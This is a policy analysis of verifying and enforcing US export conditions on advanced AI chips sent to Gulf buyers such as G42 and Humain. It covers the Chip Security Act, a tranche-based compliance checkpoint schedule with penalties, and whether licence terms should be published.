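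Another method does not use landmark servers. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a version in which neighbouring systems repeatedly check that the others are still present. The article uses systems sold to Saudi Arabia as an example. If someone removed five racks from a hall in Riyadh, the remaining racks would detect their absence. The method would not show where the hall was, but a thief would have to move the whole group to avoid detection.

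### The Chip Security Act

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country the chips are in. The software is optional, so a smuggler can choose not to use it.

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make some form of check compulsory. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that the original bill also required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed an amended version in March 2026.

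That version gives the commerce secretary one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic inspections or inventories at the approved site could qualify instead of location checks. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an operator might have time to hide a shortage. However, the Commerce Department could require surprise visits under the same wording.

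The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether the bill is practical. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. The representatives never put this in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), and Nvidia did not confirm it.

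Nvidia has also said that its chips should contain no backdoors or kill switches. Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page supporting the bill, responds that the bill forbids them. But the passage it quotes says only that nobody may read the bill as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which would disable a chip outside a set area. That answers the claim that the bill would force Nvidia to add such features, but it doesn't ban them.

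The Chip Security Act is now part of the annual defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026), in the South Korean newspaper Busan Ilbo, reports that the text includes the act and requires exported data centre chips to carry a security mechanism for detecting diversion.

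As of 9 December, the measure was not law. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote that week. The Senate also had to pass the bill, and the president had to sign it.

The committee's version of the bill covers chips sent to any foreign country, with or without a licence. If the final law does the same, it would apply to G42 and the American companies on the UAE list, and would restore some of the verification that ended with their licence conditions. But the law would concern where chips are, so it would not show who was using them remotely or how well G42 protected model weights.

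If the president signs the bill this month and the one-year deadline stays in the text, the requirement might not start until December 2027, and some of Humain's Vera Rubin chips could arrive before then. A software update could add location checks to chips already in place, but BIS would need a licence condition or the operator's agreement to make sure someone installed it.

### BIS's resources

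The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in the 2027 fiscal year. That is about a seventh of the cost of the computing equipment in one 100 MW data centre. BIS also has to police exports of far more than AI chips. Avellar and Grunewald blame BIS's enforcement problems on a small budget and outdated technology, and do not expect the increase to solve them.

The budget does not show how many inspectors could reach the Gulf. Current figures for BIS's overseas officers and yearly inspections are not readily available, and no BIS inspection of a G42 or Humain data centre is publicly known.

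The inspection workload looks manageable. If checking one chip takes five minutes, a sample of 297 takes about 25 hours, or two days for two inspectors. With another three days for travel and the report, visiting ten large Gulf sites four times a year would take 400 person-days, or about two full-time employees. Inspectors would also need technical support and time to follow up discrepancies, so four or five people may be more realistic, which BIS could staff. Tracing chips through hundreds of small resellers in other regions is a much bigger job and may compete for the same staff.

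Private auditors could make some of the routine visits. BIS has no system for accrediting them yet, and an auditor that the operator chose and paid would have a reason to overlook problems. BIS could avoid this conflict of interest by choosing the auditor itself, charging the operator a fixed fee and sending its own staff to repeat a few inspections each year. The auditor would also need the right to report to BIS without first showing its findings to the operator or the host government.

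## Compliance checkpoints and loss of access

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy of Carnegie argue for verification and a lasting power to cut off chips, but they don't set out a schedule of compliance checkpoints. Soliman's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (Middle East Institute, 2026) doesn't either. The five checkpoints below turn the Carnegie analysts' proposals into a timetable. The deadlines and penalties are suggestions, and no government has adopted them.

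The newest Gulf deal has no published schedule either. On 23 November 2026 the US government agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 would go to QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and the rest to data centres that American companies operate in Qatar. BIS will monitor compliance "on an ongoing basis", but the announcement gives no delivery stages or penalties.

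### Five checkpoints

A tranche is one part of a total chip order, delivered separately from the rest. If BIS approved 100,000 chips for a Gulf company in four tranches of 25,000, each tranche could go through these checks:

| Checkpoint | Evidence required | Who decides | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before shipment | Owners, lenders and planned customers; a security certificate; proof that the building has power | BIS, after consulting the departments of State, Defense and Energy | 60 days for a site BIS has examined, 120 for a new one |
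| On arrival | Serial numbers that match Nvidia's list | A BIS officer, or an auditor BIS has chosen | 5 days for the operator to report, then 10 to decide |
| Before operation | Tests of the security systems and customer checks, with the chips switched on | An independent assessor, then BIS | 30 days, during installation |
| At regular intervals | Half-yearly reports, quarterly visits at short notice, customer and usage records | BIS | 30 days after each report or visit |
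| Before the next tranche or renewal | The record so far, and any change of owner, site or main customers | The same officials as before shipment | 60 days |

The result depends on how serious any problem is.

| Checkpoint | Pass | Minor fault | Serious breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before shipment | The tranche ships | It ships once the buyer has fixed the fault | BIS refuses the tranche |
| On arrival | The operator may install the chips | 14 days to correct the records | Remaining chips stay sealed and further shipments stop |
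| Before operation | The centre may take customers | It opens with limits, such as no frontier model weights | The chips stay switched off |
| At regular intervals | Nothing changes | 14 days to fix the fault | BIS pauses deliveries and investigates |
| Before the next tranche or renewal | The tranche ships, or BIS renews the approval | A smaller tranche or a shorter renewal | BIS refuses the tranche or lets the approval lapse |

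A minor fault might be a report that arrives a week late, a broken camera, or a faulty chip that the operator replaced without recording it. Serious breaches would include forged records, a hidden Chinese customer above the legal threshold, and a refusal to admit inspectors. The licence should also set a limit on the number of chips missing without explanation. At a site with 35,000 chips, 350 would be a sensible limit, because quarterly samples can reliably detect a loss of that size.

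Most of these checks don't have to delay the buyer. The arrival check can happen while engineers unpack the racks, and the security tests can run alongside installation. BIS already has an export control officer presence in the UAE, according to the Federal Register text of the July rule. Someone local could therefore check a delivery there within days.

The check before operation is harder to enforce because BIS cannot switch off a data centre in Riyadh. If Humain started serving customers without permission, BIS would have to rely on Humain's wish to receive more chips.

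### Why the threat to future licences matters

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy call the threat of cutting off future export licences the US government's "strongest tool" for ensuring compliance. A buyer that cheats can keep its current AI chips, but they last only three to five years and it may be unable to replace them.

Washington can refuse a licence without anyone's cooperation, so this threat is easier to carry out than most others. It may need a foreign court's help to collect a large fine from a state-backed company, and it would need the host government's help to recover chips.

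The weakness of threatening to withhold future chips is that the buyer may not need them for years. A company that installs new chips in 2027 will not need to replace them until 2030 to 2032. A different president will be in office by then, and China may have more chips to export. Just Security's 2025 analysis identified how leverage shifts over time as a key question for the Gulf deals. Delivering chips in tranches helps because the buyer could then lose access within several months instead of several years.

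Washington also weakens the threat of cutting off chips if it attaches too many demands. Lawfare suggests making continued chip access conditional on limits to Gulf investment in Chinese AI and chip companies. Just Security raises the possibility of tying future tranches to equal progress on data centres in the United States. A buyer that could lose its next tranche over an unrelated dispute has less reason to spend money guarding its chips.

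### The deterrence calculation

A buyer that cares only about money has a reason to keep the terms if:

*probability of detection × value lost if caught > gain from the breach*

Suppose the buyer expects each of its four tranches to bring $400 million in profit. It could make an extra $100 million for every tranche delivered so far by misusing the chips, perhaps by renting them to barred customers at a premium. It believes BIS has a 50% chance of catching it. If caught, it keeps its chips and its gains but receives no more tranches. These numbers are illustrative, and the calculation ignores fines and the need for replacement chips.

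| Chips delivered | Profit still to come | Expected loss from cheating | Gain from cheating | Does the threat deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tranche | $1,200m | $600m | $100m | Yes |
| Two tranches | $800m | $400m | $200m | Yes |
| Three tranches | $400m | $200m | $300m | No |
| Four tranches | $0 | $0 | $400m | No |
| All 100,000 in one early delivery | $0 | $0 | $400m | No |

The threat of withholding later deliveries weakens with each tranche, because the buyer has less to lose and more chips to misuse. After one tranche, a detection chance above 8% is enough to deter misuse. That threshold rises to 25% after two tranches and 75% after three. After the fourth, even certain detection would not deter the buyer, because BIS has nothing left to withhold. One large early delivery puts BIS in that position from the start.

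BIS could respond by inspecting more often towards the end, or by making the later tranches larger. Suppose it sent four tranches of 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000 chips. After three deliveries the buyer would hold 60,000 chips and could gain $240 million by misusing them, but it would expect $640 million from the last tranche. At a 50% chance of detection, misuse would carry an expected loss of $320 million, so the threat of losing the last tranche would deter it until the final delivery. Buyers might accept this schedule fairly readily, because large sites open in stages anyway. The Commerce Department, for example, announced a 1 GW first phase for the planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi.

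After the final delivery, BIS has to rely on the buyer's need for replacement chips to deter cheating. If the buyer expects another $1.6 billion in profit from replacing all 100,000 chips after four years, that profit is worth about $1.27 billion today at a 6% cost of capital. With a 50% chance of detection, the expected loss from cheating is about $634 million, which exceeds the $400 million gain. Carnegie's argument therefore holds in this example, provided the buyer believes that Washington will carry out the threat. If the buyer thinks there is only a 50% chance that Washington will still refuse it chips four years later, the expected loss falls to $317 million, less than the gain from cheating.

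Doubts about whether Washington will punish breaches matter just as much earlier in the delivery schedule. If the buyer thought BIS would punish only half of the breaches it detected, the expected loss after two tranches would fall from $400 million to $200 million, no more than the gain from a breach. Better inspections can't make up for this if officials ignore the results.

The calculation is less useful when the gain is political, because a Gulf government might value a favour to Beijing, or control of its own frontier model, more than any profit from data centres. It also does not describe a technician who steals ten servers, since the company bears most of the loss, though the company would therefore have a strong reason to watch its technicians.

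### Objections to cutting off supply

Gulf companies have to arrange power, buildings and loans years before some of their chips arrive. One analyst quoted by Broadband Breakfast saw the G42 deal's slow progress as a sign of American hesitancy, while Soliman argued that uncertainty in US policy was the bigger issue. A lender might charge more for a data centre that could lose its next 25,000 chips.

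Buyers already risk losing access to chips, with fewer rules to limit that risk than they would have under checkpoints. Just Security warns that the UAE's new status may be vulnerable if relations in the region shift or leadership in Washington changes. Checkpoints would make supply more predictable if BIS committed to releasing every tranche whose buyer passed. A bank could then ask Humain for its inspection record, which is easier to assess than the chance that US policy will change.

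American companies would lose some sales. A tranche of 25,000 chips, with its servers and networking, might cost about $2.3 billion. Freifeld noted that easier exports to the UAE created revenue opportunities for US technology companies. While AI chips are scarce, Nvidia could sell most of a refused tranche to other buyers. An American cloud company renting space in the Gulf data centre would be worse off, because it could lose its capacity through no fault of its own. BIS should therefore be able to release chips to an innocent tenant that owns and controls them, even while punishing the operator.

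The most worrying objection is that Washington may not punish an ally. Freifeld also described the UAE as increasingly important to American strategy on Iran. An official who needs Emirati help this month will find reasons to overlook 400 missing chips. War on the Rocks warns that the leverage the US gains from AI infrastructure in the Gulf is fragile unless compliance can be enforced.

Washington's record elsewhere supports the worry. Zawya's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* reports that the government had not updated its trade blacklist since October 2025, the longest such gap in over a decade. When it restricted Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies in November 2026, lawmakers questioned why it had taken so long, according to International Business Times' *US Blacklists Nvidia-Linked Firm Over China Chip Fears* (2026).

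A schedule cannot force a president to punish a friendly government, but it can make leniency more awkward. Under this design, no tranche ships until an official signs a finding that the buyer has passed the compliance check. An official who wants to release chips despite a serious breach should have to sign a waiver and send the reasons to the relevant committees in Congress. Overdue decisions should go to a senior official, as with licence applications, so that opponents of a sale cannot block it through delay.

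Installed chips are also hard to recover. BIS could bar American suppliers from servicing them, but the effect would be slow, because a site with 35,000 chips might lose only about 158 a year to faults. Withdrawing software support might disrupt the site sooner, though it could also leave security flaws unpatched. American developers could remove their models, which would hurt a cloud business, but the host would still have working chips.

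BIS should therefore limit how many chips a new buyer receives until the buyer has a record of compliance. A company that cheats after a first delivery of 10,000 chips still has those chips, but it would have had 100,000 if the whole order had arrived at once.

### Penalties, cure periods and appeals

If BIS can only overlook a fault or end the whole deal, it will overlook a great many faults. Smaller penalties are easier for an official to impose on an ally. The licence could set out these responses in advance:

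- **Late report or broken camera:** BIS sends a written notice and gives the operator 14 days to fix the fault. Deliveries continue.
- **Repeated or uncorrected fault:** the operator pays for extra inspections, and BIS holds back 10% of the next tranche until it has fixed the fault.
- **Unexplained missing chips or an undisclosed owner:** BIS pauses deliveries for up to 60 days while the operator accounts for them. If it cannot, BIS halves the next tranche or refuses it.
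- **Forged records, hidden barred customers or blocked inspections:** BIS cancels the remaining tranches and refuses new licences for two years.
- **Seizure by the host government:** BIS stops deliveries to every company that government controls.

Even the smaller penalties would be large enough to matter. In the earlier example, holding back 10% of a tranche would put $40 million of profit at risk, far more than the cost of repairing a camera or hiring someone to file reports.

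The 14 days are a cure period, in which an operator can correct a fault before any penalty applies. This makes sense for mistakes, but an operator that has forged its inventory should not escape punishment by producing an accurate one when an inspector finds the forgery. BIS should, however, reduce the penalty if a company reports its own problem before anyone else discovers it. Otherwise, a manager who notices 200 missing chips may keep quiet and hope the next sample doesn't reveal the loss.

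A company should have 30 days to appeal, and officials who took no part in the finding should have another 30 to decide. The penalty for a late report could wait until the appeal is decided. A pause imposed over missing chips should stay in force during the appeal, since lifting it might send another 25,000 chips to whoever took the first ones. If the evidence is secret, the company should at least learn which site, customer or group of chips is in question. An operator that wins its appeal should get its tranche released at once, although Nvidia may have sold those chips elsewhere by then.

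### Humain's chips for 2027

Humain's expansion would suit this system well because the company will probably need a new approval for some of the roughly 21,000 Vera Rubin chips that EconoTimes reported for 2027, and BIS could attach checkpoints before those chips ship.

One option is to divide the Vera Rubin chips into tranches of 7,000 and 14,000. The dates below allow 60 days for BIS's decision, 40 for delivery and 30 for installation and testing.

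| Step | First 7,000 chips | Remaining 14,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier applies | 22 January 2027 | 23 August 2027 |
| BIS decides by | 23 March | 22 October |
| Chips arrive | 2 May | 1 December |
| Chips start work | 1 June | 31 December |

Before deciding on the rest, BIS would have nearly five months of evidence from the first 7,000 chips, including at least one surprise visit. It could also use the record of Humain's Blackwell chips. Quarterly tranches would be too close together, because BIS would have to approve each one after only a few weeks' experience of the last. The table assumes that Nvidia can supply Vera Rubin chips by May and that BIS has already examined the site. A new site would delay the first tranche by about two months.

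If the 6,000 Blackwell chips in the first phase use about 17 MW of the planned 84 MW, about 67 MW is left for the Vera Rubin phase, and the unnamed American customer's 50 MW is roughly three-quarters of that. Putting all of the customer's chips in the last tranche would give BIS more to withhold from Humain, but BIS would hesitate to refuse a tranche that an American company was waiting for. It would be better to divide both tranches between Humain and the customer in the same proportion. If Humain failed the October check, BIS could still release the customer's share, provided the customer owned those chips and controlled access to them.

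Humain has much more at stake than these 21,000 chips because it is financing grid connections for up to 1 GW. Using a full gigawatt would take at least 350,000 chips, and Humain's first delivery and October plan total at most 45,000. If Washington stopped further sales, much of that grid capacity would have no AI chips to power. Because the final tranche is a long way off, the threat of a cutoff should stay strong for several years.

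Nexithon Technologies reports that Aramco holds a 49% stake in Humain, so BIS could gain some extra security by asking Aramco to guarantee a payment if Humain breaks the terms after its last delivery. In the earlier example, with a 50% chance of detection, the payment would have to exceed $800 million to deter cheating on its own. Saudi negotiators would resist a sum that large, but a smaller guarantee could supplement the threat of withholding replacement chips.

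### G42's renewal in April 2027

G42's position is closer to the single early delivery in the table. Until its approval expires on 6 April, it can import as many AI chips without a licence as Nvidia will sell it. For now, buildings and power limit its imports. The first 200 MW of the Abu Dhabi campus can hold perhaps 70,000 to 100,000 chips, and not all of those will be G42's. That first 200 MW is only 4% of the planned 5 GW, so G42 still has a great deal to lose if its access ends.

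BIS can use the expiry date as a compliance checkpoint. The approval ends unless BIS gives notice otherwise, so an official's reluctance to confront an ally matters less. If G42 has to apply again, it should do so by the end of December so that suppliers have an answer by early February. BIS weighs an applicant's compliance record, so it has good grounds to ask for evidence.

Inspectors could count a sample of chips and test G42's monitoring system in January. A full independent security assessment would probably take longer. BIS could therefore renew the approval for six months, until 6 October 2027, and limit imports in that time to 50,000 chips, half of G42's planned annual share. The next decision would depend on the assessment:

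- **Pass:** a one-year renewal for up to 100,000 chips.
- **Minor fault:** another six months, with a smaller limit until G42 fixes the fault.
- **Serious breach:** the approval ends, and G42 needs a licence for every further shipment.

BIS would have to write the limits into G42's entry on the approved-entity list. If BIS let the approval end, G42 could keep running its existing chips, so the penalty would apply to the much larger number it still hopes to buy.

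G42 may avoid this review if it becomes an American company and BIS moves it to the part of the list without expiry dates. In July it was considering selling shares to American investors, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). American shareholders would lose money whenever BIS cut off G42's chips, and would lobby against such cutoffs. BIS should therefore keep an expiry date in G42's entry whoever owns the company.

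## Publishing the terms or keeping them secret

If only BIS and the operator have read the conditions on a Gulf data centre, BIS can check compliance but lenders, rival applicants and newspapers cannot. It therefore matters how much of the agreement is public.

### What is public so far

The Commerce Department's statement of November 2025 did not explain what its "rigorous security and reporting requirements" were.

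A few details have come out in other ways. *The United States' Precarious AI Strategy in the Middle East*, an article from the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, reports that Humain has pledged to divest from China, as G42 did. The article doesn't give a deadline or explain whether the pledge covers shareholdings, equipment or both, so outsiders can't tell whether Humain has kept it.

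Official announcements describe some promises in the agreements between governments, such as the UAE's commitment to prevent diversion. But the Commerce Department's statement mentions "landmark" AI partnerships with both countries without giving their terms, and BIS's July 2026 rule cites the May 2025 framework with the UAE without giving its terms either.

That rule is more open in that its Federal Register text names the approved recipients and sets out the application process, but it contains no security standard for data centres. The nearest thing is a promise to assess US interests case by case, including an applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record". A company in Dubai could not tell from this whether a FedRAMP High certificate would be enough. BIS also included an address column to help exporters identify G42 and Core42, but both addresses are marked "reserved".

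BIS has published more about its terms for selling chips to China than about its terms for the Gulf. Under the China terms, the Chinese buyer must screen its customers and the product must be independently tested in the United States, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). BIS has published more about China partly because that policy is a general rule for any applicant, while the Gulf approvals went to two particular companies, but it could write a general policy for the Gulf too.

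### The confidentiality law

The Export Control Reform Act makes secrecy the default for individual cases. The relevant provision, in the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*, requires the government to withhold information that it obtains through licensing, reporting requirements or enforcement. The protected material includes:

- licence applications and the licences themselves
- requests for advisory opinions, and BIS's answers
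- decisions on licences and information about them
- evidence from investigations
- information that the government obtains or supplies in connection with an international agreement

Journalists can't obtain this material through a Freedom of Information Act request because the provision exempts it from that law.

The second item matters for the UAE because companies apply to join the approved-entity list by requesting an advisory opinion. BIS adds the companies it accepts to the list, but refused requests and the reasons for refusal stay confidential, so later applicants can't learn from them. Operators' regular reports on their chips are also confidential.

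However, the commerce secretary can release any of this information after finding that doing so is in the national interest. Howard Lutnick could therefore publish the November 2025 conditions without a new law.

BIS can also publish terms without relying on the exception. It could issue a general security standard for Gulf data centres as a regulation, as it did for China, because the standard would be BIS's own policy rather than information about one applicant. The same section of the act encourages the commerce secretary to publish "best practices" for voluntary compliance programmes. BIS could also write conditions for G42 into the company's entry on the approved-entity list, which would become public when the Federal Register printed it.

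The companies could publish more themselves. The provision does not expressly ban a company from describing its own licence, although the licence itself might. G42 has already described its security system in general terms, presumably without revealing anything it considered sensitive.

### What Congress can obtain

The confidentiality rule does not allow the government to withhold information from Congress. The chair or most senior minority member of any committee with jurisdiction over export controls can request any licence, application or report, and the government must make it available. The opposition party can therefore see the Gulf conditions even when it controls neither chamber. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also has access, subject to the law that governs its audits.

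The provision sets no deadline for handing over the documents. Committee members may disclose confidential material only after the full committee decides that withholding it is contrary to the national interest.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee used this power on 19 November 2026 to publish licence data for chip sales to China. It called the release the most detailed disclosure in the act's history. That July, Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler had said that Congress had a confidential list of applications to export Nvidia's H200 chip, according to Shepardson and Freifeld. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) credits the chairman with the decision, but the law requires the full committee to make it. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that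 members voted.

Companies had asked to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and BIS had approved 879,868, about a quarter. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though some were added only after BIS approved their licences. The committee said the risk of diversion was rated "low" in every application.

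People drew different conclusions from the same numbers. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that companies on the military list had received such a large share and questioned whether Commerce had done a serious security review. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, thought approving one chip in four showed officials were not allowing everything. Nvidia said its licences came with strict conditions and limited volumes. BIS pointed out that several agencies take part in the decisions. None of them could have argued in such detail before the committee released the data.

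The same committee could request and publish the conditions on Humain's licences, or those that applied to G42 before July. Just Security expected scrutiny of the Gulf deals to increase if control of Congress changed in the November elections, and Democrats have since won control. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, already accuses BIS of approving exports of advanced chips to China with "little scrutiny".

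However, Congress can obtain only information that the government has. Since July, the government has required no licence applications or regular reports for G42's chips, so a committee that asked how well the company guarded its newest chips might receive very little information.

Lawmakers can also learn about rules before they take effect. The president must notify the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees before any proposed change to the EAR and explain why it is being made. This applied to the July rule, so the two committees should have received an explanation that the public did not.

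A bill from Mast would also require notice of individual sales. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) describes his AI Overwatch Act as giving Congress oversight similar to what it has over arms sales. Forkast reports that the committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, and that it would give Congress 30 days to pass a resolution blocking a licence. The bill had not become law by early December. It covers sales to adversaries, so Congress would have to extend it to include Saudi Arabia. Even then, a notice requirement that depends on a licence would not cover G42.

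### Who has asked for publication?

In May 2025, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy predicted that many specifics "will likely not be disclosed". They expected public reporting to reveal some signs of a deal's quality, and expected others to be available only to people in Congress and the executive branch. They also thought officials might leave some points undecided until later. They neither defended the secrecy nor objected to it, and they did not call for the terms to be public, but they did insist that the US government receive reliable information from the buyers.

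Soliman explicitly calls for publication in his memo for the Middle East Institute, arguing that "publicizing these requirements" would turn a vague mandate into a clear roadmap. An American Security Project article asks BIS to clarify what Saudi and Emirati companies must do, and suggests that the requirements could include the Carnegie proposals. This request is slightly weaker because BIS could clarify its requirements to the companies in private, but the article's author seems to want the public to know them too, since the article complains that they "remain unclear."

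### Would publication help companies and applicants?

Soliman mainly argues that chipmakers and data centre operators need certainty before they invest. Humain and G42 already know their own terms, so publishing the terms would mostly benefit lenders, suppliers and companies that have not yet applied. A smaller Saudi company could find out before designing its building that BIS wanted windowless server halls and a yearly independent assessment. Adding these later would cost more.

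Publication would probably not bring a rush of investment, since the largest projects went ahead without it. Published terms would also give little certainty if BIS could replace them within a month, so they would need a minimum notice period for changes.

Secrecy can harm security as well as investment, because a private letter binds only the company that receives it and does not warn its competitors as a published rule would. Quartz (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had told Nvidia about the licence requirement in a letter before BIS issued its May 2026 guidance on Chinese companies abroad. BIS published the guidance for everyone else only after an anonymous paper warning that "the floodgates have quietly opened" had circulated in Washington. Nobody knows how many chips moved through the gap in the year or so before that, but one source in the supply chain told Reuters that it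 was hundreds of thousands.

Another argument for publishing the terms is fairness. Suppose two Dubai companies with similar owners and equally good security apply to join the UAE list, and BIS accepts only one. Under the present rules, the rejected company can't compare its application with its rival's or show that BIS used a different test. Soliman wants public standards so that all trusted partners follow the same protocols.

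A published minimum standard would deal with much of this. Decisions would still differ, because BIS also weighs foreign policy, and a new company with obscure lenders should face more questions than Microsoft. But BIS could tell a rejected applicant whether it failed the minimum standard or met it and was rejected for other reasons.

### Could outsiders hold anyone to the terms?

Congress can already compare a buyer's conduct with its conditions, so publication would mainly help people outside government. A network engineer in Riyadh who knew that Humain's licence banned Huawei switches would recognise one as a breach. If the term were secret, the engineer might assume that BIS had allowed the switch.

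Reporters have also found things that officials missed or did not act on. The House committee released records showing two companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, in Nvidia's applications. Mast called them suspected smuggling fronts, and according to Inquisitr, The New York Times had reported that their offices were empty. Neither company replied to requests for comment. Anyone who knows a company's name can easily check whether its office is empty.

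Publishing the terms would help outsiders notice suspicious owners, unexpected equipment and missed deadlines. They would still depend on BIS for most other checks, because they can't inspect a server hall or see who is using its chips.

Published terms would also help the next administration. Its officials could read the old licence files anyway, but a buyer that had kept public promises would have a stronger case for continued supply, and a president who cut it off would have to explain why. The new officials could still change the policy, and a generous deal might even be easier to attack once voters could read it.

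The July rule shows how secrecy makes conditions easier to abandon. BIS released G42 from its licence conditions without having to list them, so the public could not see exactly what Washington had given up. If the conditions had been public, BIS would at least have faced questions about each one.

### The Emirati stake in World Liberty Financial

Some of the pressure for openness comes from business ties between Gulf leaders and President Trump's family. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is a brother of the UAE's president. *White House faces questions over UAE royal's investment in Trump family's crypto* (Bruggeman and Brennan, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that a firm associated with Sheikh Tahnoon bought a $500 million stake in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company.

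Two of Tahnoon's lieutenants signed the contract four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, according to Weiss (2026) in Fortune. The Emirati-backed firm received 49% of the company, and Trump's son Eric signed the deal. A CNN story carried by KION reports that $187 million went to Trump family entities and at least $31 million to entities belonging to the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy.

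World Liberty confirmed the transaction. Its spokesman, David Wachsman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the company made the deal because it was best for its growth. He called it "ridiculous and un-American" to hold a private American company to a unique standard when it raises capital. He also said that Trump and Witkoff had no role in the deal and had not been involved in the company since taking office. Trump has repeatedly said that his cryptocurrency businesses pose no conflict of interest.

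MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company, later paid for its $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a World Liberty stablecoin, a digital token designed to keep a steady value. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wanted Lutnick to testify about the July rule, in which BIS promised to review MGX's applications favourably. In August, The Block's *UAE 'spy sheikh' takes 49% stake in Trump family's bank venture* (2026) cited another Wall Street Journal report that Tahnoon and co-investors held 49% of the holding company for World Liberty's planned bank.

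No public evidence shows that any of these payments influenced a decision on chips. The approvals came ten months after the World Liberty contract, and a favour to G42's chairman would not explain why Humain received the same allowance as G42 on the same day. The July rule favoured only the UAE, but BIS gave military and commercial reasons for it. The promise to MGX is harder to assess because BIS gave no specific reason for singling out that company.

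Published standards would make such suspicions easier to test. If BIS required every applicant to pass the same independent assessment, outsiders could see whether G42 and MGX had passed it. If officials waived a requirement, they would have to give a reason. These disclosures could reveal unequal treatment without proving its motive, and they would not help if a conflict of interest had shaped the standard. Officials should disclose their financial interests separately, and an inspector general could examine how they made a particular decision.

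### The case for secrecy

The strongest reason for secrecy is the safety of the sites. An attacker could use guard rotas, network plans or an assessor's list of unrepaired weaknesses, and after Iran's strikes the positions of backup generators should stay secret too. The name of a security standard reveals much less, and BIS has published detailed data centre guidelines before. Hiding the address of a large campus has limited value. Satellite images show the construction in Abu Dhabi, and Just Security notes that Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened that campus in a video.

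Companies also have legitimate trade secrets. If BIS published Humain's customer contracts, a rival could see Humain's prices and approach its unnamed American tenant. Delivery figures are less sensitive after a delay. Competitors could make little use of a buyer's total for the first half of the year if it were published in December.

Confidentiality can also make companies more willing to report problems. An operator that discovers 50 missing chips may hesitate to tell BIS if the report will immediately become public. BIS should therefore publish only totals for minor faults and withhold the names of companies that report and correct their own mistakes. Serious breaches should be an exception, because other suppliers and customers may need to know about them.

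Diplomats want room to negotiate. The Saudi government might agree in private to accept American inspectors at short notice, but refuse if publishing the commitment would make it look like a loss of sovereignty. Publication would also let each country demand the best terms that any other had received. That problem already exists because the July rule is public. A common minimum standard might help American negotiators, who could point to it when a friendly government asked for an exception.

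Some officials may worry that operators will use published rules to work out how to cheat. This is a good reason to keep secret the date of the next visit and the serial numbers that inspectors will ask for. The sampling method can be public, because an operator that knows inspectors will choose 297 chips at random still can't tell which ones to keep in place.

### A three-level scheme

These arguments apply to different kinds of information, so Washington can publish some parts of a licence and keep others secret. The scheme below is a proposal, and none of the organisations that have asked for clearer terms has set out one like it.

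| Kind of term | Published for all | Shared with Congress | Restricted to inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Minimum standard, application steps and names of approved companies | Refusals and any exceptions, with reasons | Applicants' confidential evidence |
| Chip numbers | Limit for each buyer, and half-yearly deliveries after a six-month delay | Numbers by site and tranche | Serial numbers and rack positions |
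| Data centre security | Required standard and date of the last independent pass | Summary of serious weaknesses and repair deadlines | Network plans, guard rotas and full test reports |
| Ownership and Chinese equipment | Ownership limits, major shareholders and banned equipment | Large lenders and progress on divestment | Staff vetting files and intelligence leads |
| Remote use | Barred customers and uses, and the volume limit | Names of large customers with Chinese links | Full customer files and usage logs |
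| Delivery and re-export | Decision deadlines, grounds for a pause and the consent rule | Reasons for each long delay, and each consent granted | Shipping routes and dates |
| Reporting and inspection | Required frequency, methods and yearly number of visits | Results for each site | Dates of future visits and chips selected for checking |
| Breaches | Penalties, cure periods and final findings of serious breach | Waivers and summaries of open cases | Evidence, informants and investigative methods |
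| Government commitments | Main promises on security, China and investment | Full text and any side letters | Practical arrangements for site access |

Each level includes everything to its left, so Congress would also see the public terms. "Inspectors" means BIS staff and the auditors they appoint. They would see only what their work required.

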